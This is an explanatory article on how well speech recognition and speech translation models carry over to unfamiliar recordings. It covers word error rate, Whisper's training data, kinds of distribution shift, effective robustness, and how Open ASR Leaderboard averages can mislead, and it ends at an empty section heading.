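# Testing Whether Speech Models Work Outside Their Training Data: Noise, Technical Language and Zero-Shot Translation

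## What speech models are trained on and what makes a domain new

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into text in the same language, and speech translation turns it into text in another language. Some models do both. Dictation software, voice assistants and live captions depend on ASR. Speech translation can produce English subtitles for a Korean interview.

Developers train a speech recognition model on recordings paired with transcripts, adjusting a neural network until its output comes close to the transcripts. How well the model works depends a good deal on which recordings they used. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested Wav2Vec2-large, a model whose final training used 960 hours of audiobook readings. It made fewer than 2 errors per 100 words on other audiobook readings, but 32 on prompted sentences that US speakers had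 recorded on mobile devices. The two sets of recordings belong to different domains. A domain is a kind of recording, defined by its speakers, acoustics, vocabulary and speaking style.

### Word error rate

"Errors per 100 words" has a standard definition. A person writes down what the speaker said, and this reference transcript becomes the text against which researchers score the model (it can contain mistakes of its own). Software then lines up the model's output with the reference in whichever way needs the fewest changes. It counts the words the model replaced with other words (substitutions, S), the words it left out (deletions, D) and the words it added (insertions, I). Word error rate, or WER, divides the sum by N, the number of words in the reference:

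WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a doctor says "give the patient five milligrams of morphine before the scan", which is ten words, and the model writes "give the patient nine milligrams morphine before the scan again". It has substituted "nine" for "five", deleted "of" and inserted "again". The wrong dose counts as one error, the same as the missing "of", so the WER is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%.

A WER can exceed 100%, so it isn't strictly the share of words the model got wrong. Substitutions and deletions together cannot outnumber the words in the reference, but there is no limit on insertions. If a model transcribes a ten-word reference correctly and then adds twelve words nobody spoke, its WER is 120%.

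### From sound to text

A transcription program can add a sentence nobody spoke because of how it produces text. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is a useful example, partly because many later systems reuse pieces of it. As Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the program cuts audio into 30-second segments and converts each into a grid of numbers that records the strength of the sound in each of 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the grid into features, which are lists of numbers that describe each moment of sound using the sound around it as context. The other half, the decoder, writes text from those features one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the features and the text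 it has already written. Markers at the start of the output set the language and the task, so the same decoder can produce either a Spanish transcript or an English translation of a Spanish recording.

Because each token depends on the ones before it, the decoder learns from its training transcripts which words tend to follow which. A different design, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), labels each short slice of audio with a letter or a blank, then merges repeats and drops the blanks, so "CC-A-TT" becomes "CAT". Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, point out that CTC predicts each label independently of the others. That makes it fast, but it often needs a separate language model (a model of which word sequences are likely) to compete on accuracy.

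Learned word probabilities help when the audio is unclear. If a cough covers the last word of "she has high blood pressure", the decoder can still rank "pressure" far above anything else. Ginjala and colleagues mixed in noise as powerful as the speech itself, a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 decibels. The WER of the largest Whisper model rose only from 7.8% to 12.1%, and that of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a newer model with a stronger language component, from 4.7% to 7.4%. They conclude that stronger language components compensate better for noise. But a decoder can recover an unclear word more easily than a missing one. When they blanked out 30% of the audio, WER rose by about the same amount for all three models, 27 to 29 percentage points, including Wav2Vec2-large, which uses CTC and has no language model.

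The same probabilities can also override what the speaker said. In one recording by a speaker with an Indian accent, the reference ends "just grow sea monkeys". The largest Whisper model wrote "just go and see what happens", which is much likelier English and has nothing to do with sea monkeys. Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, collected other cases from recent systems: a model translates a phrase that the speaker said in a second language, or carries out a spoken "please translate" when it should have transcribed it. Simply favoring the sound over the language is no cure. When they let an acoustic score alone choose each token, WER on ordinary clear speech rose by more than 600 percentage points, nearly all of it inserted words. (The score was an improvised one, taken from the model's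 own internals, so a purpose-built acoustic model would presumably have done better.)

The text a decoder favors depends on its training data, so a decoder trained on audiobooks favors sentences like those in audiobooks. In *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020) describe this as an internal language model, which the network acquires as a by-product of training and which reflects the training domain.

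### Training data, from Whisper to now

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web that already had transcripts online, at a time when a typical academic dataset held about 1,000 hours. Of the 680,000 hours, 117,000 cover 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 pair speech in other languages with English text, from which the model learned translation. The remaining hours, roughly 438,000, are English speech with English transcripts. Coverage of the other languages is very uneven, and most had fewer than 1,000 hours. Radford and colleagues found that a language's WER halved with every sixteenfold increase in its training hours.

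There was too much text to check by hand, and its oddities affected the model. Early versions of Whisper added speaker names that were plausible but almost always wrong, because many web transcripts include the speaker's name. The team fixed this with a short extra round of training. The software that sorted recordings by language also mistook English for Welsh. Most of the 9,000 hours of supposed Welsh translation data was English speech with English captions, and Whisper translated Welsh much worse than that figure would suggest.

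Radford and colleagues also tried to filter out transcripts written by other recognition software, because they feared Whisper would learn to imitate it. Developers have since chosen to train on machine transcripts. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder pretrained on about 40 million hours of machine-labeled speech, close to sixty times Whisper's total. For *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026), Tencent's developers ran several recognizers over tens of millions of hours of web audio, combined their transcripts by vote and discarded the unreliable ones. This provides enormous variety, but a mistake that most of the recognizers share will survive the vote and enter the training data as a correct answer.

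Many recent systems also use a large language model (LLM), a network already trained on huge amounts of text, in place of a decoder that has learned only from transcripts. *Encoder Awakening via Adapters* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a projector converts the speech encoder's features into the form the LLM takes as input. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with this design that also accepts lists of expected names and terms. In March 2026, six of the ten most accurate systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking described in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), had LLM decoders.

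Smaller designs persist alongside them because LLMs are slow and use a lot of memory. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) presents encoder-only models of 470 million parameters, one of which came within 0.7% of the leaderboard's most accurate system. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) offers both CTC and decoder versions of a recognizer for more than 1,600 languages.

### Kinds of distribution shift

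A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data people use it on. Different kinds of shift need different remedies. For example, a better microphone will not help a model recognize a drug name that never occurred in its training data.

Acoustic shift covers everything that changes the sound while leaving the words alone: background noise, echo, the distance to the microphone, a compressed phone line. On recordings of Mandarin meetings, Hy ASR 3.0 got 5.5% of characters wrong with close microphones and 21.5% with distant ones. (For Chinese, which puts no spaces between words, researchers usually count characters instead.)

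The effect of vocabulary is harder to isolate because recordings about unusual subjects also tend to be made in unusual acoustic conditions. Raissi, Rossenbach and Schlüter (2025), in *Analysis of Domain Shift across ASR Architectures*, avoided this problem by using synthetic speech. They trained several recognizers on real audiobook recordings and tuned a speech synthesizer until its readings of audiobook sentences gave about the same error rates as human ones. They then used the synthesizer to read sentences from the medical literature under the same acoustic conditions. The WER of an encoder-decoder model rose from 4.3% to about 12%, even though the researchers had added a language model trained on medical text. On sentences from a trading card game, with a language model for the game, the WER was about 5%. A new subject need not be hard for a model if, like the card texts, its sentences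 are short and formulaic.

Speakers differ by accent, age and first language. Hy ASR 3.0 has a WER of 5.8% on a standard test set of English speeches from the European Parliament and 15.3% on the accented set from the same collection. Speaking style also varies within one speaker. The same person reads a prepared text in whole sentences but fills a conversation with "um", repeated words and sentences restarted halfway through. The language can also change, sometimes in the middle of a sentence. The task can change too, as when someone asks for a translation from a model trained mainly on transcription.

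The last kind is easy to overlook because it comes from transcription conventions rather than the recording. Transcribers differ in whether they include every "um" and whether they write "twenty" or "20". Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR has a setting that makes it transcribe a recording either word for word or as tidied prose. A user could want either version, but scoring one against a reference written in the other style counts differences in style as errors. Researchers reduce this problem with text normalization, which rewrites the model's transcript and the reference into a common format before scoring.

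Most real recordings combine several of these. For example, when a nurse dictates notes on a busy ward, the microphone also picks up alarms and other people's voices, and the notes include drug names that are rare in web audio. The nurse may have an accent that the training data hardly cover, and speaks in clipped phrases, correcting a dose halfway through. The hospital wants "5 mg", but the model may write "five milligrams". A high WER on such notes is not enough to tell which of these caused the errors.

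These differences can interact, so it isn't enough to test each one separately and add up the errors. Noise makes the decoder rely more on its word probabilities, which are least dependable for rare words. If an alarm blurs the middle of "hydralazine", a blood pressure drug, the model may well output "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine. Ginjala and colleagues measured a similar interaction between noise and accent. Adding noise at an SNR of 10 decibels raised the WER of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B from 7.8% to 11.3% for speakers with Indian accents. For Canadian speakers, the WER went from 4.6% to 3.9%, so a noise test with only Canadian speakers would have missed the problem.

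### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Developers often describe a result on unfamiliar data as "zero-shot", and in work on speech the term has two quite different meanings.

Public speech datasets usually come with a training portion and a test portion, which share microphones, topics and transcript style. In a dataset zero-shot test, the model is tested on a dataset without having trained on its training portion. Radford and colleagues evaluated Whisper this way, and it made far fewer errors on other datasets than a model with the same score on audiobooks.

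The other meaning, direction zero-shot, concerns translating from one language into another without any training examples in that direction. For example, a model might train on Portuguese speech with English text and on English speech with Spanish text, then be tested on translating Portuguese speech into Spanish text.

Whisper's best-known translation result is zero-shot only in the sense that the model did not train on the training portion of CoVoST2, the public speech translation dataset used to test it. Whisper scored 29.1 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation's wording matches a human one, which was a record at the time. But its training data included 68,000 hours of speech with English translations for the same languages, compared with 861 hours in CoVoST2's training portion. Radford and colleagues credit the result to those 68,000 hours. When they trained a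 medium-sized Whisper on 0.5% of the full data, it scored 0.2 BLEU, compared with 24.8 when trained on all of it. The smaller sample had less of every kind of data, including transcription, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of translation examples, but it provides no evidence that the model could translate without them.

All of Whisper's translation examples had English as the target, so its translation score doesn't show whether it can turn English speech into German text. Readers who take "zero-shot speech translation" in the direction sense will therefore credit Whisper with an ability that was not tested.

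Even a correct claim of dataset zero-shot testing may show little about how a model handles new domains, because a new dataset can come from a familiar domain. If the training data contain thousands of hours of audiobooks, for example, a test on unfamiliar audiobooks is a mild one. Outsiders can also rarely check such a claim, because they would need to know what the training data contained. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully guarantee that the models on their leaderboard were never trained on its test sets. The developers of Hy ASR 3.0 report that they removed all test recordings and near-duplicates from their training data, but users must rely on that report.

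## Measuring how accuracy carries over from one dataset to another

Nearly every speech model makes more errors on phone calls than on audiobooks, so a WER of 3% on audiobooks and 20% on phone calls isn't enough to tell whether a model copes unusually well or unusually badly with new recordings. To find out, researchers score many models on both datasets, work out how large a drop in accuracy is normal, and measure how far each model departs from that.

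### Effective robustness

The method comes from image recognition. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models that sort photographs into categories, using ImageNet, the standard dataset for the task, and other image datasets. They plotted each model as a point, with its ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on another dataset on the vertical axis. The 78 models with ordinary training all did worse on ImageNetV2, a later dataset that imitates ImageNet, but their points fell almost exactly on a line. The line's R², the share of the variation in one score that it accounts for, was 1.00 after rounding.

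The line gives the accuracy to expect on the new dataset from a model with a given accuracy on the reference dataset. Effective robustness is the distance above or below it. If acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the reference dataset, acc₂(f) its accuracy on the new one, and β the fitted relation, then:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

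The relation is straight only after a change of scale. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy removes half of the remaining errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes very few, so researchers stretch both axes near their ends. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the fitted relation as

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

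where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), expit reverses the logit, and a regression over the baseline models sets w and b.

For speech, the subtraction is reversed because a lower WER is better, so effective robustness is the predicted WER minus the actual one. The logit is also undefined for a WER above 100%. *Whisper-LM* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing relative error reductions, meaning the fraction of a baseline system's errors that a new system removes.

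Effective robustness can rank models differently from average accuracy. Suppose the fitted relation predicts a WER of 30% on phone calls for models with 3% on audiobooks, and 40% for models with 6%. Model A scores 3% on audiobooks and 20% on phone calls, and model B scores 6% and 22%. B has the higher effective robustness, 18 points to A's 10, but A makes fewer errors on both datasets, so A is the better choice for phone calls. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher testing whether a training method makes a model do better on new data than the model's score on the reference dataset would predict.

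Effective robustness needs to be read together with relative robustness, which Taori and colleagues define as the accuracy on the new dataset with a training method minus the accuracy without it. On one test with video frames, models trained to withstand deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among the models that allowed a like-for-like comparison, the method lowered accuracy on the hard frames by an average of 8.5 points. Only training on larger and more diverse data helped on several kinds of new photographs, and it did not always work.

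### Whisper's results on 13 other test sets

In 2022 Radford and colleagues applied this test to speech, comparing Whisper with models trained on LibriSpeech, a public dataset of audiobook readings. They used the easier "clean" test portion of LibriSpeech as their reference.

Whisper Large V2 and wav2vec 2.0 Large, for example, both had a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech clean. Any line that predicts WER on a new dataset from WER on LibriSpeech would give both models the same score, so a difference between their actual scores is a difference in effective robustness. On 13 other test sets, wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%.

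Radford and colleagues report that Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors, which is the average of its reductions on 13 test sets. The reductions range from 16.1%, on LibriSpeech's own harder portion, to 74.7%, on a set called Artie. The average WER fell by a similar amount, about 56%, but this calculation weights the test sets differently. WER fell by 31 points on meetings recorded with a distant microphone and by less than 4 on sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*, so the meetings contribute about eight times as much to the fall in average WER. The two sets count about equally in the average of reductions, because Whisper removed a little under half of the errors on each. Leaving out LibriSpeech's harder portion, on the grounds that it is hardly a new domain, raises the average reduction to 58.5%.

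Even the smallest Whisper model, with 39 million parameters, roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on the other datasets, although its WER of 6.7% on LibriSpeech clean would have ranked it far down the list.

Some of the gap may come from the setup. The wav2vec 2.0 model ran without a language model, while Whisper's decoder had learned word probabilities. Radford and colleagues also developed their text normalizer by looking for harmless differences that counted against Whisper, and they warn that it could be fitted to Whisper's style. Neither seems likely to explain a WER more than twice as high, but the comparison would have been fairer if wav2vec 2.0 had used a good language model.

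### Comparing people with machines

Deep Speech 2, an earlier recognizer, had a reported WER of 5.3% on LibriSpeech clean in 2015, compared with 5.8% for people. By 2021 the best model had a WER of 1.4%. But models trained on LibriSpeech that matched or beat a person on that dataset still made roughly twice as many errors as the person on other datasets.

Radford and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how much people and models have trained on the test dataset. A person who transcribes LibriSpeech for a test has usually had little or no practice on it, so the score measures how well that person handles an unfamiliar dataset. A model trained on 960 hours of LibriSpeech is tested on more of the same kind of data, so its score measures how well it handles a familiar one. Calling the model "superhuman" on LibriSpeech therefore compares two different abilities, even though the recordings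 are the same. The model may also have learned the dataset's spelling and formatting habits, which a person would have to guess.

People have heard speech all their lives, which makes them more like Whisper. Its 680,000 hours of training data amount to about 78 years of continuous audio. Neither has practiced on the particular dataset, which is what matters for the argument.

When Radford and colleagues compared them on those terms, Whisper came close to human accuracy. On their robustness chart, the best Whisper models were within the margin of error for a human transcriber, although the chart includes only one person. They also sent 25 recordings, including broadcasts, phone calls and meetings, to five professional transcription services. The service that gave its transcribers computer assistance had a WER 1.15 points below Whisper's. The purely human services were ahead by only a fraction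 of a point, which could easily be chance with 25 recordings.

### Which benchmarks predict results on other recordings

Accuracy on LibriSpeech is a poor guide to accuracy on other recordings, but another public dataset might be a better one. In *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained the same CTC recognizer separately on five public sources of English speech, and once on all five together. They tested every version on Facebook's in-house collection of social media videos, which vary widely in speakers, topics and sound quality. The table gives WER in percent without a language model. The last column averages the three difficulty levels of the video test.

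| Training data | LibriSpeech clean | Common Voice | TED-LIUM | In-house video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* sentences | 32.7 | 78.0 | 42.1 | 73.2 |
| Common Voice (volunteers reading sentences) | 36.3 | 15.4 | 47.0 | 69.8 |
| LibriSpeech | 2.7 | 29.9 | 13.0 | 38.8 |
| Phone conversations | 14.4 | 50.7 | 12.4 | 35.8 |
| TED-LIUM (TED talks) | 12.4 | 36.7 | 7.9 | 33.4 |
| All five | 2.5 | 13.2 | 5.7 | 23.8 |

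On LibriSpeech clean, the model trained on LibriSpeech has a word error rate of 2.7%, close to the 2.5% of the model trained on everything, but on video its error rate is 15 points higher than that model's. The gap widens even more for the model trained on Common Voice, from 15.4% against 13.2% on Common Voice to 69.8% against 23.8% on video. The models rank in the same order on TED-LIUM as on video, except that the two worst are swapped. When Likhomanenko and colleagues fitted a line for each test set, TED-LIUM predicted the video results best, with an R² of 0.9, and Common Voice worst, with 0.2.

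They also tried to predict the video results from all the test sets at once. With seven scores per model but only six models, the regression had more unknowns than data points, so it could fit perfectly even if the scores had no predictive value. They then added a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. Only TED-LIUM kept a substantial positive weight, while the weights for LibriSpeech clean and the *Wall Street Journal* set dropped to zero. They say a firm conclusion would require a larger study.

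They claim overall that the average WER over enough benchmarks is a good proxy for real-world performance. The table supports this for large differences, since the model trained on everything is well ahead both on average and on video. The evidence is weaker for small differences. The LibriSpeech model had a better public average than the TED-LIUM model, 17.4% against 20.0%, but did worse on video. The table also includes only one real-world collection, and TED-LIUM scores might predict accuracy on hospital dictation or radio traffic much less well.

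A small amount of data matching the test made a large difference. A model trained on 5,000 hours of the in-house video had an average WER of 20.5% on the video test. The model trained on all five public sources had the same average WER after further training on one hour of video.

### Accuracy on the line

If models' scores on a reference dataset and a new one fall close to a line, the model with the best reference score is also the best choice for the new data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how often this happens with more than 3,000 image models. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first, tested them on both, and plotted the results on stretched axes. The points formed a line for several different shifts, including satellite photographs from later years (R² of 0.98). Changing a model's design, size or training time, or training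 it on a smaller random sample of the same data, moved it along the line rather than off it.

The pattern has clear exceptions. In one dataset, models must find tumors in tissue images, and the new data come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Adding a certain kind of random noise to images also weakened the relation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that errors in the data, combined with irrelevant features that a model can rely on, can even reverse the relation, so that models with better reference scores do worse on new data.

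Checking directly whether accuracy on two datasets follows a line requires correct answers for the new data, and anyone who has those can just score the models. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured agreement between models instead. Two models agree on an image when they give it the same label, right or wrong, so measuring agreement takes no correct answers. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy on two datasets follows a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks does too, with nearly the same slope and intercept, and that when accuracy doesn't follow a line, neither does agreement.

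This turns into a procedure:

1. Run several models on the reference dataset and on the unlabeled new data, and record how often each pair agrees on each.
2. Plot the pairs and check that they form a line. If they don't, the estimate is unreliable.
3. Take the slope a and intercept b of that line and apply them to each model's known reference accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = a · Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit, which stretches the axis much as the logit does. A more accurate version, which needs at least three models, also uses each model's agreement with the others. Where the linear relationship held, this version's estimates were usually within about 2 points of the true accuracy, though the error was 3.9 points on one dataset. On the two datasets where the relationship did not hold, the error was about 5 points.

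The procedure does not carry over directly to speech recognition, because two good transcripts of a long sentence will often differ in at least one word. Instead, one can count the words that differ, using one model's transcript as the reference for the other's. Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2025) built an estimator on this idea in *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*. It predicts a model's WER from the WER of its transcript against a stronger model's transcript and a measure of how well its transcript matches the audio. The estimator is trained on public datasets that have reference transcripts, so the recordings of interest need none. Without the comparison to the stronger model, the average error in the estimated number of wrong words roughly tripled.

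They report estimates within single digits of the true WER in every setting, but their own results include larger misses. For NVIDIA's Canary-1B on accented speeches from the European Parliament, the estimate was 12.1% and the true WER was 23.2%. Smaller misses can matter just as much when choosing a model. On medical consultations, Canary-1B had a WER of 16.2% and Whisper large-v3 had 18.7%, but the estimates were 13.4% and 12.0%, so a clinic relying on them would have chosen the worse model. The estimates are probably too low because models share mistakes. If two models make the same error on a drug name, their transcripts agree and the estimate counts the word as correct.

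### Two studies of speech that seem to disagree

In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, Baranger and Maison (2025) tested for accuracy on the line, a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data, in models that recognize one-second spoken commands such as "yes" or a digit. They trained 40 models of different designs and sizes on the same 25 hours of recordings, then compared each model's accuracy on clean commands with its accuracy on the same commands in noise. The relationship was linear, with an R² of 0.71 for models trained on clean speech and above 0.87 for models trained with noise. It was less clear when the new data came from other datasets of commands. It almost vanished when the models took their input from HuBERT, a large pretrained speech network, because they all reached similarly high accuracy,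 which left little variation for a line to explain.

Derrida, Duroselle and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic Domain Shift in Spoken Language Identification*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that accuracy in a model's own domain does not reliably predict its accuracy elsewhere. Their models identify whether a clip is in French, Spanish, German or Mandarin. They trained the same design four times, once each on clean speech, speech with background chatter, speech with wind noise, and speech distorted by an overloaded microphone. The model trained on wind had the lowest accuracy in its own domain, 81.2%, against 95.3% for the clean-speech model, but the highest average over all four domains, 87.3%. Transfer also depended on direction. The wind model scored 82.6% on chatter, while the chatter model scored 61.1% on wind.

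The two studies vary different things. Baranger and Maison compared different models trained on the same recordings, which is the situation in which Miller and colleagues found lines. Derrida and colleagues trained the same model on different data, which is what moved models off the line in the work of Taori and of Radford. The two studies' in-domain scores also come from four different tests. The models can't be compared on a common scale, because 81.2% on speech in wind may well be a greater achievement than 95.3% on clean speech.

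Some of the regularity returns when results on each test are compared with results on clean speech. The three models not trained on wind rank in the same order on wind as on clean speech, and the same is true of the three not trained on microphone distortion. Of the three not trained on chatter, two swap places. Three models per test are far too few to establish a pattern, but the results are compatible with both studies being right.

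Choosing between commercial products is more like the second study, because each company trains on its own data. A buyer cannot assume that the product with the best benchmark score will also be the most accurate on other recordings.

### The reference dataset and undisclosed training data

When models have different training data, the choice of reference dataset can decide which looks more robust. Shi and colleagues showed this with image models, some trained on ImageNet and others on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models did when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC. A model does relatively badly on a reference dataset unlike its training data, so the line predicts a low score on new data, and the model then scores above that prediction.

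They correct for this by predicting the new score from two reference datasets, one matched to each kind of training data:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

For models trained on LAION, another web collection of captioned images, this brought the average effective robustness down from 6.0 points to zero.

The same objection applies to Whisper's test. Because wav2vec 2.0 was trained on LibriSpeech and Whisper was not, their equal scores of 2.7% may understate how good Whisper is in general, and some of Whisper's measured robustness could come from wav2vec 2.0's advantage on LibriSpeech. Whisper does have lower error rates on the 13 other test sets, but it is unclear whether it carries its accuracy over to new data unusually well or is simply a better recognizer than its LibriSpeech score suggests.

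The two-reference method could help answer that, but it requires a test set that matches Whisper's training data, which OpenAI has not released. In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this problem by training models of Whisper's design on documented data. They gathered 3 million hours of English audio with transcripts from the web, filtered it to 1 million hours for training, and published the list of recordings. Their medium-sized model had an average WER of 12.8% over 14 test sets, compared with 12.4% for the equivalent Whisper model. Their models also did much better on five unfamiliar test sets than a line fitted to the results of 11 LibriSpeech-trained models would predict. This makes it unlikely that Whisper's result depended on something hidden in its data. The earlier objection still applies, though, because the only reference was again LibriSpeech, which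 matches the training data of the 11 comparison models.

Knowing a model's training data also shows which tests are still valid. Ngo and colleagues trained a comparison model on a mixture of academic datasets that included the training portions of many of their test sets, so only two sets were left for measuring the model's robustness.

### Too few models to fit a line

Taori and colleagues based their line on 78 ordinary models, and some of Miller's lines are based on more than 1,000. The numbers are much smaller in speech. The main baseline of Ngo and colleagues has 11 models, and the one for their academic mixture has 3. A straight line can pass exactly through any two points, so three models give hardly any evidence of how far a typical model is from the line. A company comparing five or six products, all with different training data, cannot reliably estimate what drop is normal, but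 it can still compare their error rates on the recordings it cares about.

Leading models also have such similar reference scores that a fitted line does little to distinguish them. Ngo and colleagues report a WER on LibriSpeech clean of 2.7% for Whisper large-v2 and 2.2% for the faster large-v3-turbo, which is nearly a fifth lower. Both models average 12.1% over all 14 test sets.

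## What an average score leaves out

People choosing a speech recognizer often start with the Open ASR Leaderboard, which the AI company Hugging Face maintains with outside contributors. It sorts systems by average WER and covered 86 of them in March 2026. The average depends on which recordings are included, how much each one counts, and which differences in wording the scoring software ignores, so the system with the best average can be a poor choice for a particular use.

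### How the leaderboard calculates its average

The main ranking uses English clips of up to 30 seconds, drawn from eight test sets, according to Srivastav and colleagues. Two are the easier and harder portions of LibriSpeech, and two contain companies' financial calls (Earnings22 and SPGISpeech). The other four contain TED talks (TED-LIUM), speeches in the European Parliament (VoxPopuli), meetings (AMI), and a mixture of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos (GigaSpeech).

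For each test set, the software divides the total number of errors across all clips by the total number of words in the references. It then averages the eight error rates, giving each equal weight. Because SPGISpeech has 100 hours of audio and TED-LIUM has 3, a mistake in a TED talk affects the average roughly 33 times as much as a mistake in an SPGISpeech call. Weighting the sets by length would not clearly be better, because SPGISpeech would then account for 58% of the score and the AMI meetings for 5%.

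AMI is the only one of the eight datasets that consists entirely of spontaneous speech. If a company picks a model for transcribing meetings by its average score, meetings count for one eighth of that score and audiobooks for at least a quarter.

### Which systems lead

The leaderboard has two more rankings, one for English recordings longer than 30 seconds and one for German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. The table gives average WER in percent for six systems in March 2026.

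| System | Short English | Long English | Five other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42 | 9.73 | 3.83 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63 | 11.2 | English only |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83 | 7.32 | 2.67 |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 6.21 | 8.34 | 3.23 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 6.32 | 10.7 | 4.81 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 7.44 | 11.2 | 4.81 |

Cohere Transcribe led on short English clips, but on long recordings it was well behind four commercial services. ElevenLabs Scribe v2 came first on long recordings and on the other languages, although it ranked only seventh on short English clips. Canary Qwen was nearly two points ahead of Whisper on short clips but no better on long ones. Srivastav and colleagues don't know exactly why the order changes. They suggest that systems differ in how they cut long audio into pieces, how much context they can use and how they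 handle "um"s and false starts. They also suggest that commercial developers may have tuned their systems for long recordings.

The low figures in the last column come entirely from recordings of people reading aloud, which is the easiest kind of speech to recognize, so they don't mean that these systems are better at Spanish than at English.

Supporting more languages can also reduce accuracy somewhat in English. When NVIDIA extended Parakeet from English to 25 languages, its average error rate on short English rose from 6.05% to 6.32%. Extending Canary from 4 languages to 25 raised its rate from 6.50% to 7.15%. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, which covers more than 1,600 languages, ranked only 53rd on short English, but on the five other languages it beat Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which was more than two points ahead of it in English.

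Newer models have since overtaken the leaders from March. In *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard*, Faisal (2026) reports an average of 4.39% for a model that Cohere released in December. That put it first among models anyone can download and third overall, behind two commercial services. But Faisal gives 6.26% for the earlier Cohere model, compared with 5.42% in March, so the tests or the scoring have probably changed since then.

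Something similar happened to the ranking for long recordings. In November 2025, Srivastav and colleagues reported a WER of 6.43% for Whisper Large v3 and 6.68% for NVIDIA's Parakeet CTC 1.1B. By March 2026, the same models scored 11.2% and 12.9%, most likely because harder recordings had entered the average when the leaderboard went from 11 datasets to 12. Whisper's lead over Parakeet CTC also grew from a quarter of a point to 1.7 points, although neither model had changed, so it isn't safe to compare averages from different dates.

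### Weighting the scores for a particular use

Someone who knows what they will be transcribing can replace the leaderboard's weights with their own:

WER in use = w₁ · WER₁ + w₂ · WER₂ + …

Here WER₁ is a system's error rate on the first kind of recording, and w₁ is the share of all spoken words that will come from recordings of that kind. The weights add up to 1. They should be shares of words rather than files or hours, because WER is a rate per word.

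Suppose system A has a WER of 3% on read speech and 20% on conversation, while system B has 5% and 14%. A benchmark with four sets of read speech and one of conversation gives A an average of (4 × 3 + 20) / 5 = 6.4%, and B an average of (4 × 5 + 14) / 5 = 6.8%, so A ranks higher. A call center where 80% of the words come from conversation would see a different result:

- A: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 20 = 16.6%
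- B: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 14 = 12.2%

B would make about a quarter fewer errors. The two systems make the same number of errors when conversation supplies 25% of the words, slightly more than the 20% in this example's benchmark. Above 25%, B makes fewer.

In published results, Cohere Transcribe's error rate was 0.41 points lower than Scribe v2's on short English clips but 2.41 points higher on long recordings. If those error rates held in use, Scribe v2 would be more accurate overall for anyone who gets more than about 15% of their words from long recordings.

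The leaderboard's website now makes some of this easy. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes switches that include or exclude individual datasets from the average, and a column that shows how many places each system moves up or down when the selection changes. Someone interested only in meetings and financial calls can leave out the audiobooks.

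Reweighting the average can't make up for missing kinds of recordings. No mixture of audiobooks, TED talks and financial calls resembles a doctor dictating notes on a ward. Even for a user's own meetings, the AMI score is a good estimate only if the microphones, rooms and speakers are similar.

WER also weights every word in a recording equally. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports that Whisper Large v3 and Parakeet v3 both had a WER near 10% on recordings of workplace speech. But Whisper correctly transcribed 87% of exact values, such as phone numbers and file paths, compared with 79% for Parakeet.

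### How text normalization works

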